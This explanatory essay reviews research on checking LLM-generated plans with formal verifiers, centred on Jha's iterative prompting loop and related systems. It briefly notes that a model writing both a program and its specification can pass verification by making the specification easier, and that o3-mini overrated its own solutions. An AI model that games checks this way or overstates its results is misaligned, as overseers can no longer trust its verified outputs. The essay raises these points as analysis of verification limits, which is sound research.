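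VeriPlan relied on templates for its rules. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that accepts free text and lets users delete a wrong translation and enter the rule again. The researchers compared 36 translated rules with versions written by a person and found an average similarity of 83%, based on matching characters rather than meaning. Most of the errors were in the names of events or conditions, which are fairly easy to repair, but in four cases the model dropped part of the logic. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking, but the translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a plan that served it after dinner would pass. As in the empty-hand example, a missing condition makes the check too lenient.

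Lee and colleagues also use an LLM to translate the *plan* into the model checker's language, which is another source of error. In one recipe, the model recorded dicing tomatoes as mixing instead of chopping. The checker then evaluates a slightly different plan from the one the user will follow. The ICAA loop largely avoids this by making the model choose from a fixed list of actions, which a simple program can read.

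Showing users the formal rule translated back into English helps them catch only translation errors. Someone who forgot to say that the hand must be empty will read a rule with the same omission and probably approve it. The English version may also hide errors if the model adds a condition that the formal rule lacks.

Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) reviewed earlier work in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* and found that models write small, well-defined statements better than complete specifications. One tool wrote hardware assertions, which are single checkable statements, with 89% accuracy. Another wrote fuller program specifications and succeeded on 279 of 384 programs (73%). The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a rule like "pick-up" should be among the easier ones to write. In their own experiments, Beg and colleagues still had a formal methods expert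 check every specification the model produced.

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested models without such a reviewer. The researchers gave nine models 154 tasks from a verification competition, described in English, and had each model write the specification, the program and the proof together. The best model passed the verifier on 9.4% of the tasks after five attempts. The researchers then asked the models whether the specifications in their passing solutions matched the intended problem, and on average the models judged that only 43% did. The researchers inspected some of these solutions and found the judgments mostly honest, except those of o3-mini, which was overconfident.

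The pass rates are from early 2025 and are out of date. A more lasting problem is that output can pass and still be wrong, because a verifier has no access to what the user meant. A model that writes both the program and its specification can pass by making the specification easier to satisfy. The ICAA loop is safer from this because its constraints come from what a person wrote in English and stay fixed while the model revises its plan. If rejected plans could also lead to changes in the constraints, the loop would tend to settle on lenient ones.

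### From a correct plan to a safe action

Even if the specification matches exactly what its author meant, a plan can fail because the robot's surroundings differ from the description. The camera may report b2 on the table when it is on b3, or the gripper may drop a block. If each action works as specified 99% of the time, a twelve-step plan runs without a fault only about 89% of the time (0.99^12), even though the verifier correctly accepted it. The system can reduce this risk by observing the result of each action and rechecking the rest of the plan from the new position, but then it depends on its sensors.

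In Blocksworld, nothing moves unless the hand moves it, and the starting position is always known. Jha and colleagues are interested in harder settings. They open with autonomous vehicles and assistive robots that must cope with uncertainty in a changing environment, and they acknowledge that a complete specification is infeasible. A partial specification can still rule out particular disasters, such as entering a closed road, but it gives no protection against those nobody thought to list. Jha later worked on perception and uncertainty, where some of the remaining problems lie.

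### Errors that no specification covers

The method is narrower than the word "dehallucinating" in the ICAA paper's title suggests. Formal checking works for plans because it's easier to state what a plan must achieve than to find one. The specification "every action is legal and b5 ends up on b3" describes a correct plan without listing its steps. But to reject every wrong answer to a question such as who designed a particular bridge, a specification would already have to contain the right name. A program can look the name up in a database, but the answer is then only as reliable as the database. A program can also catch some contradictions, such as a person who died before being born, but it will miss any false claim that is consistent with the others.

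Many requirements for plans are also too vague to express in logic. U-Define sends only strict rules to the model checker. For preferences such as "keep a relaxing pace", it has another LLM rate the plan from one to five stars, which gives no formal guarantee. Even in Blocksworld, where the verifier checks the plan, nothing checks the model's English explanation of it, so a correct plan can come with a false account of why it works.

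## How the paper was received and where Jha took the idea

The ICAA paper has drawn little discussion, so hardly anyone has raised these limits in print. The University of Colorado Boulder's record for *Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting* listed 35 citations in June 2026, three years after the conference. That is modest for an early paper on such a popular subject, though other databases may count differently. The paper seems to have had no press coverage, replication or dedicated critique. The closest thing to an outside test is the Arizona State work on feedback and repeated guessing, which does not cite the paper.

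### What other researchers cite it for

Some of the citations have little to do with the prompting loop. *HALO* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2023) presents a standard vocabulary for cataloguing hallucinations. It cites the ICAA paper once, for dialogue, in a list of works that document hallucination in various tasks, and doesn't mention the paper's remedy.

*A Concise Review of Hallucinations in LLMs and their Mitigation* (Pulkundwar, Sonkar and colleagues, 2025) presents the method in Jha's paper as a remedy and calls for more research on formal methods, but it is weak evidence that the method works. It discusses the method alongside fine-tuning, although the method doesn't change the model's weights. One of its tables lists 1% factual errors for "Formal Prompting", the lowest of four methods. The review gives no source for this figure, and the Blocksworld experiments did not measure anything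 similar. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so the 1% is apparently the share of the method's errors that are factual, not the rate at which the method makes errors.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) cite nothing by Jha in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, a research program for the whole field, though they too propose returning a solver's errors to the LLM. They would use this feedback to correct the translation step, which the ICAA loop leaves unchecked. In their example, an LLM has to find a day when three people can meet. Its first Z3 code records that David is free on Monday or Tuesday but doesn't rule out the other days, so the solver could choose a day when he is busy. They suggest catching such omissions by generating test cases and having several LLMs critique the code.

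Jha's later papers have fared somewhat better. For their 2026 literature review, *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Alexandra Newcomb and Omar Ochoa selected 34 studies from 1,193 search results. Twelve of those used some form of iteration or repair. Newcomb and Ochoa omit the ICAA paper but cover the conference version of the follow-up paper. They twice cite that paper's loop as an example of the automatic checking during generation that they say the field needs, whereas many other researchers inspect the output by hand.

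The review also covers a 2024 paper by Sumit Kumar Jha, Susmit Jha, Rickard Ewetz and Alvaro Velasquez, all of whom worked on the follow-up paper. In it, the LLM takes an English description and writes a C program, a formal model of that program, and a "functor" that maps parts of the code to parts of the model. If the code fails to compile or the model checker finds a counterexample, the LLM corrects the faulty piece and updates the others to match. The functor addresses a weakness of formal checking, since a proof about a model is no use if the model doesn't describe the code. But because the LLM also writes the functor, the mapping helps a human reviewer without proving that the code and model agree.

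Newcomb and Ochoa's main finding is that LLMs are fairly good at the syntax of formal languages and much worse at capturing the intended meaning. GPT-4's faulty translations of the Blocksworld rules fit this pattern. There are exceptions, such as one study in which GPT-4 never produced a formal model that compiled on the first attempt. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the finding may not hold for current models.

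*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), the one study to use GPT-5, had LLMs translate both a plan and its requirement into logic for a model checker. GPT-5 did well at producing valid formal models, and GPT-4o did much worse. This does not settle the matter, however. Newcomb and Ochoa list the study, along with the 2024 functor paper, among those that largely do not address whether the output has the intended meaning. Ramani and colleagues cite Jha's work on jointly generating code and models as an example of LLMs guiding verification.

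### Yang's objection about humans in the loop

The most direct criticism of the method is a single sentence in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, which Yunhao Yang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in October 2023. They group Jha's loop with an earlier method of Yang's and object that both still have humans in the loop. The objection seems to contradict the abstract of the ICAA paper, which presents error detection as automatic.

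The two sides are mostly describing different stages, since people prepare the problem and the loop then runs without them. The Texas method divides the work the same way. It prompts a model for several plans for a driving task, converts each into a form that a model checker can process, and ranks the plans by how many rules they satisfy. It then fine-tunes the model to prefer the higher-ranked plans. But the rules come from a task designer or an existing rule book, and the description of the traffic system comes from experts or manuals. The method does eliminate the repeated human rating of answers that ordinary preference fine-tuning requires, but Jha's loop never needed those ratings.

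More importantly, the methods differ in what they guarantee. Fine-tuning raised the share of rules that the model's plans satisfied from 60% to above 90%. A model trained this way can answer quickly without a verifier, but some of its plans will still break rules. In Jha's loop, the verifier checks every plan before the system returns it. Engineers could also combine the two, and a fine-tuned model would probably need fewer rounds.

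### Other ways to use formal feedback

Later systems use the verifier's findings differently. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses them to improve the standing instructions in the prompt. Its verifier measures the share of safety rules that a batch of plans violates, and an LLM rewrites the instructions to reduce that share. After ten rewrites, GPT-4o's plans for a ground robot satisfied 86% of the rules on test tasks, up from 32%. The earlier fine-tuning method scored 98% on the same test but only 63% on an indoor robot and 75% on a robot arm, where the rewritten prompt scored 88% and 85%. The improvement therefore carries over to new problems, whereas the ICAA loop starts again with each one.

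These scores depend on what the rules require. The researchers describe one rule as requiring the robot to always stop after it observes a pedestrian, but their formula only requires it to stop at some later time. A robot that drove past the pedestrian and stopped at the end of the street would comply.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Jha's design. An LLM tries to work out a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of text strings, from examples of strings that do and don't belong to the set. A program compares the LLM's guess with the correct pattern and returns strings that only one of them matches. It can also return something similar to prefix feedback, a "clustered" counterexample that stands for many strings at once, such as every string consisting of an S, any digit and "#run".

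They also found that LLMs may propose patterns that conflict with counterexamples already in the prompt, which a solver in the learner's role would never do. They address this with an inner loop that tests each new pattern against all the earlier counterexamples and prompts for a repair if it fails. Jha's loop could similarly check whether a new plan begins with a forbidden prefix before passing it to the solver.

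On the hardest tasks in two test sets, the full system raised the success rate from 3.2% to 38.1% in one and from 38.9% to 74.1% in the other. The baseline was ordinary prompting without counterexamples, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses the LLM at an earlier stage. The LLM writes a heuristic, a function that guides a conventional planner's search toward the goal. A checker tests the function on training problems and returns a counterexample whenever the function lacks a required property. The planner then produces the plans. A bad heuristic can make the planner slow or keep it from finding a plan, but it shouldn't lead to an illegal plan.

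The ICAA paper should not be credited with these designs. *LAD-VF* does not cite Jha, and neither do Liu and colleagues in their discussion of related work. CEGIS was already well known, and several groups could easily have thought of adding an LLM to it on their own.

### TrinityAI

Jha's own work took a broader direction. He is principal investigator of an SRI-led team in Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. The team calls its system TrinityAI, for "Trustworthy, Resilient, and Interpretable AI". SRI's project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, uses the name TrinityNS and lists SRI's funding as 5.4 million. Jha's slides date TrinityAI to 2017, so it did not grow out of the ICAA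 paper.

Jha says he wants the combination so that the system can cope with inputs unlike its training data, resist deliberate manipulation and give a rationale for its decisions. DARPA's program adds a practical reason. Engineers can already monitor a learned system and switch to a safe fallback when it misbehaves, but the system can't complete its mission if it keeps falling back. A planning loop that keeps rejecting plans has the same problem, even if it is safe.

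TrinityAI's design borrows from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and compares its predictions with what arrives. In TrinityAI, neural networks recognize objects, large multimodal models track what the objects are doing, and logic programs interpret the situation using background knowledge. The upper layers also send predictions down to the recognition layer. For example, if they have tracked a car to a parked truck, they can predict a half-hidden car behind the truck.

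In the May 2025 talk *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, Jha reported a test of this idea. With half of each object hidden, a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 79%, while TrinityAI's fell only from 96% to 93%. Bicycles made up only 1% of the objects, so poor accuracy on them had little effect on these averages. TrinityAI recognized 31% of the half-hidden bicycles, compared with the classifier's 2%, but that is still too low for a vehicle to be safe.

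Upper layers check lower ones in TrinityAI, much as the solver checks the LLM in the ICAA loop. But TrinityAI's checks rely on predictions, which can be wrong in a way that a sound proof cannot. Disagreement between layers is a reason for doubt, but both layers can be wrong even when they agree.

### Solvers become tools

Two talks from 2025 appear to be Jha's latest public statements on the subject. (A 2026 talk on formally verified reasoning, *Intrinsic AI Assurance*, is by Sumit Kumar Jha, the co-author with the similar name, who is now at the University of Florida.)

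In the May talk, Jha replaced TrinityAI's fixed layers with a group of cooperating agents called SANSHA. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, now occupy the top reasoning layer, with "dedicated reasoning engines available as a tool". Jha justified moving them up by saying that they can take in more text and reason better than before. They would break a complex task into simpler ones and use smaller models or solvers to do them. Jha had also shown cases where TrinityAI failed at quantitative, spatial or temporal reasoning, and named the lack of specialized reasoning as a key limitation. For assurance, the agents' conclusions should be consistent between layers and within each layer.

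This could weaken the ICAA loop's guarantee, though Jha did not present it as a retreat from the loop. In the loop, the solver's result determines whether the system outputs a plan. A model that has a solver only as a tool may fail to call it, send it the wrong query or not use its result. An engineer could restore the guarantee by adding a compulsory final check, which Jha's design does not rule out. Consistency among the agents cannot replace that check, because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

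### A photograph or a bullet

Jha said the two main challenges in assuring such a system are measuring how uncertain the models are and verifying that their concepts match each other's and people's. An example in the May talk involves both. One model describes a person in military gear as ready to take a shot, meaning a photograph. Another identifies the object in the person's hands as a gun, with only 30% confidence. The system loses that uncertainty, interprets "shot" as gunfire and classifies the person as a threat.

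A plan verifier would not catch this because it takes the description of the situation as given. If the description lists the person as a threat, a plan for dealing with a threat can pass every check. In Jha's corrected version, the system concludes that the person is not a threat, which is also premature if the chance of a gun is still 30%. That chance is far too low to justify shooting someone, but it may be a good reason to keep a distance.

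In *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, a 2025 summer-school talk, Jha proposed that each layer pass on a probability distribution instead of a single decision, so that such numbers don't get lost. For language models, the group samples several answers and clusters those with the same meaning. It also fine-tunes small add-on components that estimate uncertainty. Jha said the combination can help detect when a model is hallucinating. The 2023 follow-up paper had objected to fine-tuning for a different purpose, teaching a model the facts of a domain. Unlike the 2023 loop, this method needs no full specification of a correct answer, but it produces a warning rather than a proof.

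For the second challenge, Jha's group uses large models to check small ones. A small image classifier may label an image a truck for the wrong reasons, so the researchers use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to test whether the classifier associates trucks more strongly with wheels than with beaks. In the 2023 work, people wrote the specification and a solver checked the neural network against it, whereas here CLIP supplies part of the specification, so its errors could carry over into the check.

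This work still uses explicit rules. One rule in the summer-school talk requires a self-driving car to brake in the next time step if it is going faster than 25 miles per hour and another car is within 25 meters. A program can check this rule exactly, but only if it has the other car's location. In Jha's design, a vision-language model supplies such spatial relationships. The group tested eight of these models and found that they could do this only to a limited extent off the shelf, though fine-tuning improved them significantly.
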